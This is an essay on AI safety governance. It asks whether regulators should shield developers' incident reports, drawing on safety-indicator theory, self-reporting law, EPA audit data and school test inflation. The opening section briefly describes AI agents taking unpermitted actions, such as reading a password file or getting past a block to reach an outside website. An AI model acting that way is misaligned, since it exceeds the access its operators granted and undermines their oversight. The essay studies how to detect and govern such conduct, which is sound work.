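# Safety Data for Learning or for Enforcement: Whether AI Regulators Should Protect What Developers Report

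## Two uses of a safety indicator and why they are said to conflict

A safety indicator is a measured quantity used as a sign of how safe a system or organisation is. Airlines count near-collisions, refineries count leaks, and hospitals count patient falls. An AI developer can count unauthorised agent actions, which is how many times a month an AI agent (a system that carries out computer tasks by itself, running commands or browsing the web) did something its operators had not permitted. For example, an agent might open a password file that its task did not require, or reach an outside website through a gap in a block. Developers disclosed several serious cases of this kind in 2026.

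An engineer on the agent team wants to see the list behind the count, and she wants it to be long. Even a blocked attempt that harmed nobody matters to her, because it may lead her to a permission that somebody set too broadly. If the count goes from 40 in March to 80 in April, she has 80 entries to read instead of 40. A regulator has to decide whether the company controls its agents well enough, whether it does so worse than its competitors, and whether to order a change or seek a fine. To him 80 looks worse than 40, and he needs the figure to mean the same thing at every company. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, already requires developers to report the most serious incidents to the state.

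The engineer is using the indicator for learning. She wants to find and fix faults, and no penalty or reward depends on the value. The regulator is using it for accountability, which means judging, ranking, rewarding or punishing whoever produced the figure. Most entries on the list will be near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, explains why safety work relies on them so heavily. Disasters at any one site are too rare to yield a rate, so managers who want to know how they are doing have to count events earlier in the causal chain that happen more often.

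The diagnostic value of an indicator is how much a reader can learn about actual safety from changes in it. This value can be low even before anyone has a motive to distort the figure. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) points out that a doubling of reported AI harms could mean that systems fail more often, that people report more, that detection has improved or that deployment has doubled. Eighty unauthorised actions from twice as many agents is the same rate per agent as forty from the original number. The engineer can get round this problem by reading the entries, but a regulator who sees only totals from several companies mostly cannot.

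The two uses are said to conflict because staff who expect a penalty for a high count can lower it without making the agents safer. Armstrong, Brewster and colleagues (2018), in *Taking the heat or taking the temperature?*, quote the physician Donald Berwick, who wrote in 1989 that hardly any measure of people's performance is "robust enough to survive the fear of those who are measured". If he is right, the regulator's use of the count makes it unreliable for the engineer, and eventually for the regulator too. Writers on factory quality control, accidents and hospital performance have each made a version of this argument, though they agree much less about the remedy than about the danger.

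### Fear and padded figures

W. Edwards Deming was an American statistician whose quality control methods Japanese manufacturers adopted after the Second World War. One of the fourteen points for managers in his book *Out of the Crisis* (1986) was to drive out fear. *Deming's 14 Points*, a chapter in an online textbook, quotes his reason, which was that fear in any form causes the firm losses through "impaired performance and padded figures". A worker who dreads the monthly review reports whatever output will get him through it. His manager then runs the plant using a false number, and the fault that reduced output goes unfixed.

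Deming also thought that such reviews fell on the wrong people. In his view, most poor work came from the system, and exhorting a worker whose materials were defective would achieve nothing. So he wanted managers to drop targets and slogans for the workforce. He accepted that people need goals of their own, but he objected to one person setting a numerical goal for another without showing how to reach it. He called management by numerical goal "usually management by fear", according to a collection of his sayings at the Deming Institute. He insisted on measurement but did not want managers to judge workers by it.

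Social scientists have stated the same worry as two laws. Campbell's law, after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people try to use it for control. Candid's *Measurement Tension* retells one of Campbell's examples, in which the American "war on crime" of 1968 to 1971 got its results by downgrading the seriousness of recorded incidents.

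Goodhart's version does not require anybody to lie. Hopkins writes that once consequences attach to an indicator, there is an incentive "to manage the indicator itself", but some indicators are easier to manage than others. A manager whose bonus depends on how many people have completed safety training can shorten the course with a clear conscience, but he would have to be at least a little dishonest to understate a rate of equipment failure.

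A count of unauthorised agent actions depends on how the developer defines "unauthorised". Even "fire" needs a long definition: after the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, the inquiry panel that wanted the company to count fires had to specify that a shorted switch counted and a blaze in an office rubbish bin did not. An AI developer must likewise decide whether to count blocked attempts, or actions that the instructions neither allowed nor forbade. A team under pressure can settle each of these questions in its own favour without writing down anything false. So although the agent count looks like a failure count, which ought to be fairly robust, its robustness is probably closer to that of the training figures than to that of the failure rates.

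### Where punishment stays

Even if fear of punishment makes reports less reliable, writers on just culture reject giving immunity to everyone who files one. In a just culture, people can report honest errors without punishment, but the organisation still punishes recklessness and deliberate wrongdoing. The British psychologist James Reason gave the idea its best-known form in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). He argued that people report only to an organisation they trust, and that an organisation would lose that trust by granting blanket immunity, just as it would by blaming people for every error.

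The line between the two kinds of conduct is hard to draw. Marx (2001), in *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"*, tried to draw it for hospital executives who were setting up a system for reporting blood-transfusion errors. Hospitals needed better reporting. Lucian Leape of Harvard had told Congress that their reporting systems picked up only 2 to 3 per cent of major errors. Marx sorts conduct into four overlapping categories. Human error is doing something other than what one should have done, without intending the result. Negligence is failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed. Recklessness is seeing a substantial and unjustifiable risk and going ahead anyway. A knowing violation is deliberately breaking a rule, whether or not one sees any danger in doing so.

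His three cases show the labels at work:

- A technologist on her way to fetch a patient's own stored blood stops to answer a colleague's question, forgets, and takes donor blood. A computer check catches the mistake.
- A phlebotomist knows that she must label tubes at the bedside, but the patient is annoyed by the lights, so she does it at the nurses' station. She labels somebody else's tube by mistake, and the patient has a moderately severe reaction to the wrong blood.
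- A technologist who is avoiding her supervisor forges a colleague's initials on the form for a required second check. The blood is correct and nobody comes to harm.

Only the phlebotomist's patient suffered, yet most people will think the forger behaved worst. An employer who punishes by outcome would punish the phlebotomist most. Marx describes a Texas hospital that gave 5 points for a medication error that did no harm and 70 for one that caused a death, and could dismiss staff who scored above 55. He estimates that an intoxicated nurse who was lucky might score between 10 and 20, while a careful nurse whose patient died would score in the 80s or 90s.

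Punishing knowing violations is a more sensible rule, and the US Federal Aviation Administration adopted something like it for pilots who report themselves. The phlebotomist would still be punished under it. Marx objects that such violations are widespread. One American airline found a knowing breach of company policy in over half of its maintenance mishaps, mostly because shortcuts had become normal and staff did not realise how much risk this added. An organisation most needs to hear about these cases. If every deliberate breach brings discipline, the phlebotomist will say that she followed procedure and does not know how the tube got the wrong label.

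So Marx favours recklessness as the threshold. He concedes that negligence is contested, and includes the opposing argument from the commentary to the Model Penal Code, an influential American draft of criminal law, that people who know carelessness may bring punishment have one more reason to take care. He replies that aviation and industrial safety programmes achieved "tremendous reductions" in accidents once staff could come forward. He gives no figures, and the programmes changed other things at the same time, so this is weaker support than it sounds. By the time of a later interview with PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, he had reduced the scheme to three classes of human fallibility. The usual version puts "at-risk" behaviour, such as the phlebotomist's shortcut, between error and recklessness, and prescribes coaching for it.

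### Separate measures for separate purposes

The third literature is more about the data than the guilty employee. Solberg, Mosser and McDonald (1997) worked with clinicians in Minnesota who had grown wary of all measurement. In *The 3 Faces of Performance-Measurement*, they argued that these clinicians were confusing three activities. Measurement for improvement helps a clinic choose a problem, establish a baseline and check whether a new process works. Measurement for accountability gives outsiders the results they care about, such as complication rates or costs, but usually does little to explain what caused them. Measurement for research is typically too slow and elaborate to help a single clinic fix its problems.

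The two uses also require different standards of evidence. *Getting the measure of quality* (Raleigh and Foot, 2010) compares an indicator for judgement to a dial and an indicator for improvement to a tin opener. A dial has to give a reading that nobody can dispute, so it needs good data, statistical reliability, adjustment for the difficulty of each organisation's cases, and certainty about who was responsible. A tin opener only has to prompt someone to investigate, and poor data is often enough for that. The engineer's list of agent actions is an indicator for improvement, and a regulator who fines companies on the basis of it is using it as an indicator for judgement.

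This reasoning leads easily to the view that the two uses should be kept apart. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Solberg and colleagues warned that outsiders who take over locally collected data for accountability may defeat the purpose of improvement. Richard Lilford and co-authors went further, according to *Comparative indicators for cancer network management in England*, and proposed that outside bodies should not use comparative outcome data to judge hospitals at all. Freeman's (2002) literature review, *Using performance indicators to improve health care quality in the public sector*, drew the same distinction between external verification and internal improvement. One of the major problems he listed was that indicator systems can undermine the conditions improvement requires.

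### Where the three part ways

Deming would abolish numerical targets. Writers in the Solberg tradition accept them so long as they rest on other data, and just-culture writers mostly deal with single acts. The best evidence against Deming comes from Texas City, where BP's count of leaks rose 52 per cent, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. No bonus or penalty depended on the count, and managers did not learn from it. Hopkins concludes that it "was not a measure that mattered to BP", and wants senior managers' pay to depend on such figures.

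The same refinery also provides evidence for Deming's view. Bonuses did depend on the rate of recordable injuries, which was a third of the industry average before the explosion. In 2004 the rate had improved so much that BP made an extra payment to the whole workforce. Three people died at the site that year, but the rate excluded deaths. Accountability certainly improved the reported rate, but the rate did not reflect the dangers in the process equipment that led to the explosion.

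Marx wrote for executives and left it to the employer to draw the line between error and recklessness. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, argues in *Just Culture* (2007) that definitions alone cannot settle where the line falls. Somebody has to draw it, usually after the event, and Dekker thinks that who draws it matters more than how it is worded. The problem is harder when the reporter is a company. All three of Marx's cases depend on what one employee knew, but when a developer releases an agent after its own tests found unauthorised actions, the decision has passed through committees and executives who were also considering competitors. If the developer classifies its own conduct, its reports will seldom describe that conduct as reckless. If a regulator later uses the report to classify the conduct, the developer has a strong incentive to write a less revealing one.

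The question with the most direct evidence is whether one dataset can serve both uses. Raleigh and Foot think the purposes "are not mutually exclusive", since most health systems need some of each. *Room for resilience*, a study of accountability in hospitals, suggests that scores could support learning if managers treated them as a reason to ask how they came about. But Armstrong and colleagues found that a serious attempt to keep blame out went badly. The NHS Safety Thermometer was a monthly census of about 200,000 patients in England, recording four common harms, including pressure ulcers and falls. Its designers meant it purely for local improvement. The researchers spent 115 hours observing staff across 19 organisations and conducted 126 interviews, and found that staff at every level tended to see it as one more way to allocate blame. The organisers published the results, payments depended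 on taking part, and the definitions left room for argument about whose fault a harm was.

That is evidence of what staff believed, not of how far the figures drifted. Australia took the opposite approach, with a single system for general-practice networks that openly combined accountability with improvement. Gardner, Sibthorpe and Longstaff (2008), in *National quality and performance system for Divisions of General Practice*, found that the government had not settled how to analyse the data or feed it back, and that the early emphasis on improvement had faded. They also cite Freeman's argument that unclear aims lead to disputes over who owns the data and what it means. In both countries, the stated purpose mattered less than what people outside the clinic could do with the data.

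### What the law can protect

A legislature that wants developers to report can restrict what outsiders do with the reports. It can do this in several ways, which people often call "confidential" without distinguishing them. Suppose a developer tells a regulator that one of its AI agents entered a customer's database without permission. The customer's lawyer, a state prosecutor and a journalist would all like to see the report.

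An evidentiary privilege prevents the customer's lawyer from demanding the document before trial or using it in court. It normally covers only the document, not the events it describes, so the lawyer can still ask for the server logs and question the engineers.

Use immunity is a promise that the report itself will not be used as evidence against the reporter. The prosecutor may still read the report and prove the same facts by other means. The value of this protection depends largely on whether the law allows derivative use, which means using the report to find other, unprotected evidence. If it does, a developer that describes exactly which logs show an intrusion loses most of the benefit of immunity. If it does not, the prosecutor may have to show that each piece of evidence came from another source, which can prevent prosecution even when the conduct was reckless.

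Under a public-records exemption, the agency may refuse a journalist's freedom-of-information request for the report. By itself, the exemption does not restrain the regulator or the prosecutor, and it does not necessarily defeat a court order that the customer's lawyer obtains. It therefore helps a developer that fears bad publicity a good deal, but does almost nothing for one that fears a fine, and Deming's argument about fear still applies fully to the second developer.

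## A simple model of what a firm detects, records and reports

Before anyone can count an event, somebody has to notice it and somebody has to write it down as an event of the relevant kind. The number of reports is therefore

R = N × d × q

where N is the number of events that occur, d is the share of them that the firm detects, and q is the share of detected events that its staff record.

Suppose an AI developer's agents have 200 near misses in a year. The developer detects 80 per cent of them (d = 0.8) and staff record 90 per cent of those (q = 0.9), which gives 200 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 144 reports. The regulator then announces fines based on the count. The developer stops monitoring some tools that it considers low-risk, and d falls to 0.5. Reviewers begin to give the agents the benefit of the doubt when instructions were unclear, and q falls to 0.6. The next year the agents again have 200 near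 misses, but the developer reports only 60. Reports have fallen by 58 per cent, although the agents are no safer. A regulator who assumed that d and q had not changed would estimate about 83 near misses. The developer's engineers also lose information, because 140 near misses now go unrecorded instead of 56.

The equation holds by definition for any count without false or duplicate entries. The claim that penalties lower d and q while N stays the same is open to dispute, and the assumption about N is the weaker part. Regulators impose fines to give developers a reason to have fewer near misses. If the developer also halved its near misses to 100, it would report 30. The regulator would see reports fall by 79 per cent and correctly conclude that safety had improved, but would overestimate the improvement. An opponent of penalties would then have to show that the missing reports would have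 prevented more harm than the fines did.

The claim about d and q fails when the firm does not control the counting. A customer whose own logs record an agent entering its database can count the intrusion whether or not the developer wants it counted. Where outsiders or automatic equipment do the counting, fear of punishment has little effect on d and q, so R follows N closely and a regulator can punish a high count without losing much information. But if the developer decides what the equipment treats as an event and can switch it off, the automatic log is still a form of self-report.

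An outside auditor can also help estimate the number of near misses without counting them all. Suppose an auditor with direct access to the agents' activity finds 50 near misses and looks them up in the developer's records. If 36 are there, d × q is about 0.72, and 144 reports imply about 200 near misses. If 15 are there, d × q is about 0.3, and 60 reports also imply about 200. The method assumes that the auditor's 50 were no easier for the developer to spot than the rest. If they were easier, the auditor will overestimate d × q and underestimate the number of near misses.

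### The decision to tell the regulator

Once staff have recorded an event, the company's executives and lawyers may still have to decide whether to tell the regulator. Suppose the penalty is $1 million and there is a 10 per cent chance that the regulator will find out independently. Staying silent then costs the company $100,000 on average. A company that cares only about money will report if doing so costs no more than that, so the regulator has to reduce the penalty for reported events by at least 90 per cent.

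The regulator can also make silence more expensive. If a company that hides an event pays $5 million in total once somebody finds out, silence costs an average of $500,000, and a 50 per cent discount is enough. In general, the smallest sufficient discount is 1 − pS/F, where p is the chance of independent discovery, S is the penalty for a concealed event and F is the ordinary penalty. With F at $1 million, the figures are:

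| Chance of independent discovery | Discount needed if a concealed event costs $1 million | Discount needed if a concealed event costs $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 75% |
| 10% | 90% | 50% |
| 20% | 80% | none |
| 50% | 50% | none |

So the better a regulator is at finding events itself, the less leniency it needs to offer firms for reporting them. A regulator with no inspectors, no access to logs and no whistleblowers has to waive nearly the whole penalty to get firms to report anything.

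The calculation counts only the fine. Suppose that an event also costs the company $150,000 in legal claims and lost customers once it becomes known. Silence then has an expected cost of 10 per cent of $1.15 million, or $115,000, while reporting costs $150,000 even if the regulator waives the whole fine. No discount on the fine will persuade this company to report, because it would also need protection from the claims and the publicity, which the regulator cannot provide by waiving its own fines.

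On the simplest assumptions, a 90 per cent discount for reporting does not weaken deterrence. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) works out the best scheme for an authority that catches only some offenders. As *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) summarises the result, an offender who reports should pay a guaranteed sum equivalent to the uncertain sanction he would face if he kept quiet. In the example that is $100,000. With or without the discount, a company that could prevent the event for $80,000 will do so, and one that would have to spend $150,000 will not. With the discount, however, the second company reports the event and pays. The regulator saves the cost of catching it, and the company avoids a gamble, which is a benefit if it dislikes risk.

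This result holds only if the regulator keeps looking for firms that stay silent. If it cuts its investigators because so many companies are reporting, the chance of discovery falls and last year's discount is no longer enough. A regulator may also want to set the penalty for reporting firms below the equivalent sum. Stafford describes later work by the economist Robert Innes, who showed that lower penalties for reporting can bring earlier repair of the damage, since firms that report must clean up while those that hide clean up only when caught. Innes also found that lower penalties can make firms less careful in the first place.

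### The decision to look

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, offenders know what they have done, but a company often does not know until it investigates, and the law can give it a reason not to. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, named this problem, and Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, illustrated it with an example. Under strict liability, a firm pays a fine, F, for each employee offence the government detects, however careful the firm was. Suppose that without monitoring five employees break the law and the government has a one in five chance of detecting each offence. The firm expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × F, or F. With monitoring, only three employees break the law, but the chance of detection rises to one in two, partly because the government can now obtain the firm's own records. The firm then expects to pay 3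 × 1/2 × F, or 1.5F, plus the cost of monitoring.

So the firm does not monitor, although monitoring would prevent two offences. A larger fine discourages monitoring further, because monitoring adds half a million dollars to the firm's expected fines at $1 million an offence and five million at $10 million. Arlen and Kraakman give the example of a securities firm that considers recording its brokers' telephone calls. The tapes would discourage fraud, but they would also be excellent evidence against the firm. Arlen and Kraakman also mention Princeton Newport, a trading firm against which the government used the firm's own documents and taped calls.

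Monitoring can also lower a firm's expected fines. In a variant of the example, monitoring reduces the offences to two and raises the chance of detection only to one in three. The firm's expected fines fall by a third of F, so it will monitor if monitoring costs less than that. It will still tend to monitor too little, because society gains from three prevented offences while the firm saves only a third of one fine. The perverse effect disappears when the firm's responsibility is obvious anyway. After a refinery explosion, finding out which manager was at fault adds little to what the company already owes. Near misses are at the opposite extreme, because there is usually no victim to complain and the firm's own records may be the only evidence.

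This affects the cheaper of the two reporting schemes above. Suppose that a company that did not know about an event pays only the ordinary $1 million penalty if somebody else finds it. Not knowing about an event costs the company $100,000 on average. Once it finds the event, it must either report it and pay $500,000 or hide it and pay the same on average. Each event it discovers therefore costs it an extra $400,000, less whatever it saves by fixing the fault. The heavy penalty for concealment would keep the company honest about the events it knows of, but would also encourage it to discover fewer. The 90 per cent discount avoids this problem because finding and reporting an event costs $100,000, the same as not knowing about it.

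Arlen and Kraakman's main remedy is to punish firms for failing to monitor. Under duty-based liability, a firm that monitors properly escapes liability for the offences that happen anyway, so monitoring no longer increases the fines it expects to pay. If proper monitoring costs M and the fine is 2M, their firm expects to pay 2M if it does not monitor and M if it does. Courts would have to know what proper monitoring is, and an uncertain standard can make firms do too much or too little. Arlen and Kraakman accept this, but think that even a badly specified duty will produce some monitoring where strict liability may produce none.

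They do not want to let diligent firms off completely, because a firm that pays nothing for the harm it causes will expand a harmful business too far. They favour a high penalty that is reduced for firms that monitor and report, but is still substantial for every firm. They judged that the environmental audit privileges many American states had adopted, which kept a company's own audits out of court, did not create the right incentives to monitor, investigate and report.

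Their analysis is mainly about intentional wrongdoing, which monitoring reduces because employees fear being caught. Monitoring an AI agent reduces near misses only if engineers read the results and change something. The benefit of monitoring therefore depends on how well the firm fixes the problems it finds, and a firm that fixes them slowly has even less reason to monitor.

### What happened under the EPA's Audit Policy

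The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried something close to these schemes in its 1995 Audit Policy, which offered reduced penalties to any facility that found, disclosed and corrected its own violations. Companies had complained that their own audits could be used against them. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (2000) quotes one writer who said an audit could become a "prosecutorial road map".

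The EPA's notice listed four incentives. The agency would waive the punitive part of the fine or reduce it by 75 per cent, would not recommend criminal prosecution, and would not routinely ask for audit reports. According to Stafford, a full waiver had nine conditions. The facility had to find the violation through an audit or a similar systematic check, and disclose it within 21 days (10 in the original version) and before any inspection had been announced. It normally had to correct the violation within 60 days. The policy excluded repeat violations, violations that caused serious harm, and those found through legally required monitoring. A facility that met every condition except systematic discovery got the 75 per cent reduction.

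Even with a full waiver, the facility still owed whatever it had saved by breaking the rule, so that nobody could profit by violating first and confessing afterwards. Regulators inspected only about 3 per cent of hazardous-waste facilities in 2001. Suppose a facility has a 3 per cent chance of being caught for a violation that saved it $10,000 and carries a punitive fine of $90,000. Staying silent costs it $3,000 on average and disclosing costs $10,000, so it will stay silent. If it instead failed to file a form, saving $500 and risking a punitive fine of $49,500, silence costs $1,500 on average and disclosure costs $500. On these figures, facilities would disclose little besides paperwork violations.

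Evidence from the EPA roughly fits this model. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared disclosed violations with those the EPA found in its ordinary enforcement, and concluded that the typical self-audited violation was relatively minor. According to Stafford, their cases date from 1994 to 1999, and over 90 per cent of the disclosed violations concerned reporting and record-keeping. There are other possible explanations. Audits may find missing forms more easily than illegal emissions, and Pfaff and Sanchirico suggested that companies might disclose small violations as "red herrings" to deter inspectors from looking for larger ones.

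Stafford tested whether such a trick could work. She used a freedom-of-information request to find out which of about 631,000 facilities subject to federal hazardous-waste rules had disclosed a violation in 2001. Only 325 had. She then estimated how disclosure affected the chance of an inspection in 2002. Facilities that disclose differ from others in ways that also attract inspectors, so she modelled disclosure and inspection together. To isolate the effect of disclosure, she used state laws that gave disclosers immunity from civil penalties, which should affect a facility's decision to disclose but not a regulator's decision to inspect.

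Disclosure reduced the chance of inspection the next year by about four-fifths on average. For a representative facility, the chance fell from 1.87 per cent to 0.04 per cent. The effect was larger for facilities with bad records. For a representative facility with at least one detected violation in the previous five years, the chance fell from 15.33 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. A company with a serious problem could therefore make an inspection the next year much less likely by disclosing a minor one. Stafford shows that companies had this opportunity, but not that any used it. Because so few facilities disclosed, the total effect on enforcement must have been small.

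Stafford's results support the link between detection and reporting. Facilities that regulators had inspected often were more likely to disclose violations, and those they had not inspected for five years were less likely. State immunity laws also increased disclosure, but laws that only made audits privileged had no detectable effect. Stafford argues that privilege makes auditing less risky but gives a facility no direct reason to confess. The findings about state laws are less secure than the one about inspections. She could not observe undetected violations, so a facility might disclose more because it broke more rules. The effect of immunity was also no longer statistically significant when she restricted the analysis to the roughly 35,000 largest waste producers.

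She also warns against judging such a policy by its disclosures alone. In her theoretical model, a facility can audit itself and fix what it finds without telling anyone, so regulators would see an R of zero even if the facility was learning a great deal.

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) examined whether disclosure reliably indicates that a company is policing itself. According to Boston College's *Is Voluntary Disclosure a Signal of Effective Self-Policing?*, they studied American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. Regulators again moved enforcement away from the companies that had disclosed. Companies that disclosed and committed themselves to self-policing went on to comply better and pollute less, and Toffel and Short concluded that the reduced enforcement was warranted.

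In a 2008 draft, Toffel and Short found that facilities with clean records that promised to police themselves had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution and faced less scrutiny from regulators. They found no evidence of either among facilities with poor records. In Stafford's hazardous-waste data, facilities with poor records got the largest reduction in inspections. The two studies cover different programmes, so regulators may not have relaxed scrutiny of these facilities in both. But if disclosure is a good sign only from companies that already behave well, a regulator should not let a company with a poor record use it to escape inspection. The improvements also don't prove that disclosure caused them, because a company may disclose once it has already decided to clean up.

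### Measured work and managers' pay

The model has so far treated the firm as a single decision-maker, but the people who detect and record events also have other work to do. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied an employee who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. If the tasks compete for the employee's time, stronger rewards for the measured task draw effort away from the others, and, as with Goodhart's law, this can happen without anyone cheating. The employer may therefore do better with weak incentives, or even a fixed wage, although strong ones would raise measured output.

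The same reasoning applies to rewards for reporting as well as to punishments for a high count. If a developer praises teams for the number of near misses they file, staff will file the ones that take two minutes to describe and put off the complicated failure that would take a week to reconstruct. The effect weakens when doing one task makes the other easier. An engineer who must reproduce a fault in order to report it has already done much of the work of fixing it.

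Hopkins's shortened training course is an example of the same shift in safety work. In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, he adds that managers judged by how many of an audit's corrective actions they complete may do each one less thoroughly. He still wants to tie safety indicators to pay, because he thinks an indicator is worth developing only if the organisation uses it to drive improvement.

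The case of BP's Texas City refinery supports this view. There, d and q must have been good enough for the rising count of leaks to serve as a warning, but managers did not act on it. Half of the ordinary worker's bonus depended on cutting costs and only a tenth on safety, measured by recordable injuries. In senior managers' individual contracts, health, safety and the environment typically counted for less than a fifth, and none of these contracts included process safety, which covers leaks, fires and explosions.

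Even those small weights seem to have affected the reported injury rate. Hopkins thinks that a bonus matters partly as praise, especially to executives whose shares are worth far more to them than any safety payment. For the same reason, a regulator who publishes counts but imposes no fines should expect to influence behaviour. It is hard to tell whether the bonuses at Texas City reduced injuries or only the reporting of them. Hopkins trusts failure counts more than activity counts, but a recordable injury is a failure count, and a supervisor can discourage staff from reporting one without altering any record.

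Hopkins's own proposals are more careful than a bonus for a low number. He would give each senior manager goals within that person's control. A personnel manager, who has no influence over gas leaks, could be responsible for keeping safety-critical posts filled. The goals need not be numerical. He describes a chief executive who sets objectives for each manager and then judges whether the manager met most of them, met all of them, or exceeded them. When an activity indicator is poor, Hopkins would first investigate why. The manager may have lacked the resources to do the work, and in that case a penalty would only distort the figures.

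This brings Hopkins close to Arlen and Kraakman, who would reduce a firm's penalty if it had looked properly for problems. Both would base consequences more on what people do about safety and less on how many events they report. A regulator could do the same with an AI developer by fining it for leaving a known fault open, but not for logging 144 near misses. This would take more work than checking a total, because an inspector would have to judge whether each repair was adequate.

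## Texas school tests and staff appraisals: the same thing measured with and without stakes

An auditor who finds 50 near misses and checks whether they appear in the developer's log is measuring the same thing a second time, with nothing at stake. Schools and employers have made such paired measurements for decades, mostly without meaning to. A school district may give one test whose results can get a principal fired and another that has no consequences for anyone. The difference between the two sets of results is a rough guide to how much distortion Campbell's law produces in practice, though other factors also contribute to the difference.

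### Texas

In the 1990s Texas judged its schools by the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS). Students had to pass it to graduate from high school, and the scores affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Scores rose so fast, especially among black and Hispanic students, that people talked of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000), a RAND paper, compared those gains with results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples of students take every few years. NAEP gives no scores for individual students or schools, so nobody has much reason to prepare for it.

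The two tests also differ in how they are run. Texas teachers gave the TAAS to their own classes. The state published the questions afterwards, and the next year's questions looked much the same. For NAEP, a third party chooses the schools, trained consultants run the sessions, and each student answers only a sample of the questions.

To compare tests with different scales, Klein and colleagues expressed gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. For comparison, third graders in small classes in Tennessee read about 0.25 standard deviations better than those in large ones. Between 1994 and 1998, the reading scores of white fourth graders in Texas rose by 0.31 on the TAAS and 0.13 on NAEP. Black and Hispanic students gained more than white students on the TAAS, up to 0.49, but students of colour gained only 0.15 on NAEP. Fourth graders nationwide improved about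 as much on NAEP as those in Texas. Texas clearly beat the national trend only in fourth-grade mathematics, where its NAEP gains were between 0.25 and 0.43. Even there, the TAAS gains were much larger, although the two tests covered partly different years.

The two tests differed even more on the gap between white and black students. On NAEP in 1998, white fourth graders scored a full standard deviation above black fourth graders in reading, and that gap had widened slightly over the previous four years. On the TAAS the gap started smaller and shrank until it was about half the NAEP gap. The state's education commissioner said that Texas had "been able to close the gap in achievement", but the NAEP results did not support that claim.

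Another RAND team had praised Texas's NAEP gains earlier that year, and Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes the two papers as seemingly contradictory. The papers used different data and methods, and their findings differ mainly on how well Texas did compared with other states. That dispute does not change the mismatch between results on the state's own test and on NAEP.

If NAEP is the better guide, about 60 per cent of the white students' reading gain on the TAAS was not a general improvement in reading. Some of that 60 per cent may not be distortion, because the TAAS followed the Texas curriculum and NAEP did not, so schools that taught the curriculum better would have gained more on the TAAS. Klein and colleagues did not compare the content of the two tests. They asked how different reading and mathematics could be in Texas from the rest of the country. That is a fair reply to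 the claim that content explains the whole difference, but it does not help to show how much of the 60 per cent came from content and how much from distortion.

Some other explanations make the mismatch in gains larger. A number of students got nearly every TAAS question right and had little room to improve. Because white students scored higher on average, this ceiling would have made the racial gap look narrower than it was, but it would also have held the TAAS gains down. The NAEP gains may be too high, because Texas was excluding more students with disabilities from the test and more students were dropping out or repeating a year.

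Klein and colleagues suspected that schools were spending a lot of class time practicing the kinds of question in the TAAS, and that poorer schools were doing so most. They had some evidence from a separate study. In 1997 they gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the students had taken the TAAS. They then calculated the correlation between the results, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none, first for individual students and then for school averages.

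| Tests compared | Correlation across students | Correlation across schools |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford mathematics and Stanford science | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Stanford mathematics and a hands-on science test | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| TAAS mathematics and Stanford mathematics | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| TAAS mathematics and the hands-on science test | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| TAAS mathematics and TAAS reading | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Texas was using the TAAS to judge schools. The test was moderately good at picking out the stronger students, but schools' averages on it were almost unrelated to their averages on any of the other tests. The usual link with poverty was also missing from TAAS mathematics. On the other tests, schools with more children receiving subsidised lunches did worse, but on TAAS mathematics the schools with the most and the fewest such children both did better than those in the middle. Klein and colleagues were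 reluctant to generalise from 20 schools that they had not chosen to be representative. With so few schools, a true correlation of 0.4 could easily come out near zero, though one of 0.78 almost certainly would not.

### Chicago

Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, incentives and behavior*, used individual Chicago students' scores from several years before the city attached consequences to its test, which let him account for the earlier trend. From 1996, the city required third, sixth and eighth graders to reach a minimum score on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills to move up a grade. In autumn 1997 it held back about a fifth of its third graders. It also put schools with very low reading scores on probation, and could replace their staff if they did not improve. By 2000, scores were about 0.3 standard deviations above the predicted level in mathematics and 0.2 in reading. Scores had barely changed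 in other Midwestern cities without such a policy, including Milwaukee and St Louis.

Chicago's children also took an Illinois state test that had no direct consequences for schools or students. Jacob found that the policy did not raise younger students' scores on this test. In *High Stakes in Chicago*, an Education Next article for general readers, he declines to conclude from this that the gains on the Iowa test were inflated. The Iowa test had more computation, while the state test had more problem-solving and some questions with several correct answers. Children may also have started trying harder on the Iowa test and less hard on the state test, which would have made the results diverge even if the two tests had been identical. Before 1996, the state test arguably mattered more to schools than the Iowa test, because local newspapers printed its results every year.

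Jacob then looked at individual questions on the Iowa test and found that students improved by about 7 percentage points on number concepts and computation, but by only 4.3 on problem-solving. Teachers had probably concentrated on skills that the test weighted heavily and that were easier to teach. Students left fewer questions blank, but guessing accounted for only a small part of the gain, because they also answered a larger share of attempted questions correctly.

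Whether narrow learning like this counts as distortion depends on what someone wants to learn from the score. The testing specialist Daniel Koretz wrote that a better score is "of no interest" unless it justifies the inference that students have mastered the wider subject. Jacob objects that a child who has learned to add fractions has learned something worthwhile. Both can be right, because the child's parents should be pleased, but city officials who take the score as a measure of mathematics in general will overestimate their schools. A regulator could make the same mistake with an AI developer that fixes only the agent faults on the official list. The developer's agents would be safer in those respects, but the falling fault count would overstate how safe they were overall.

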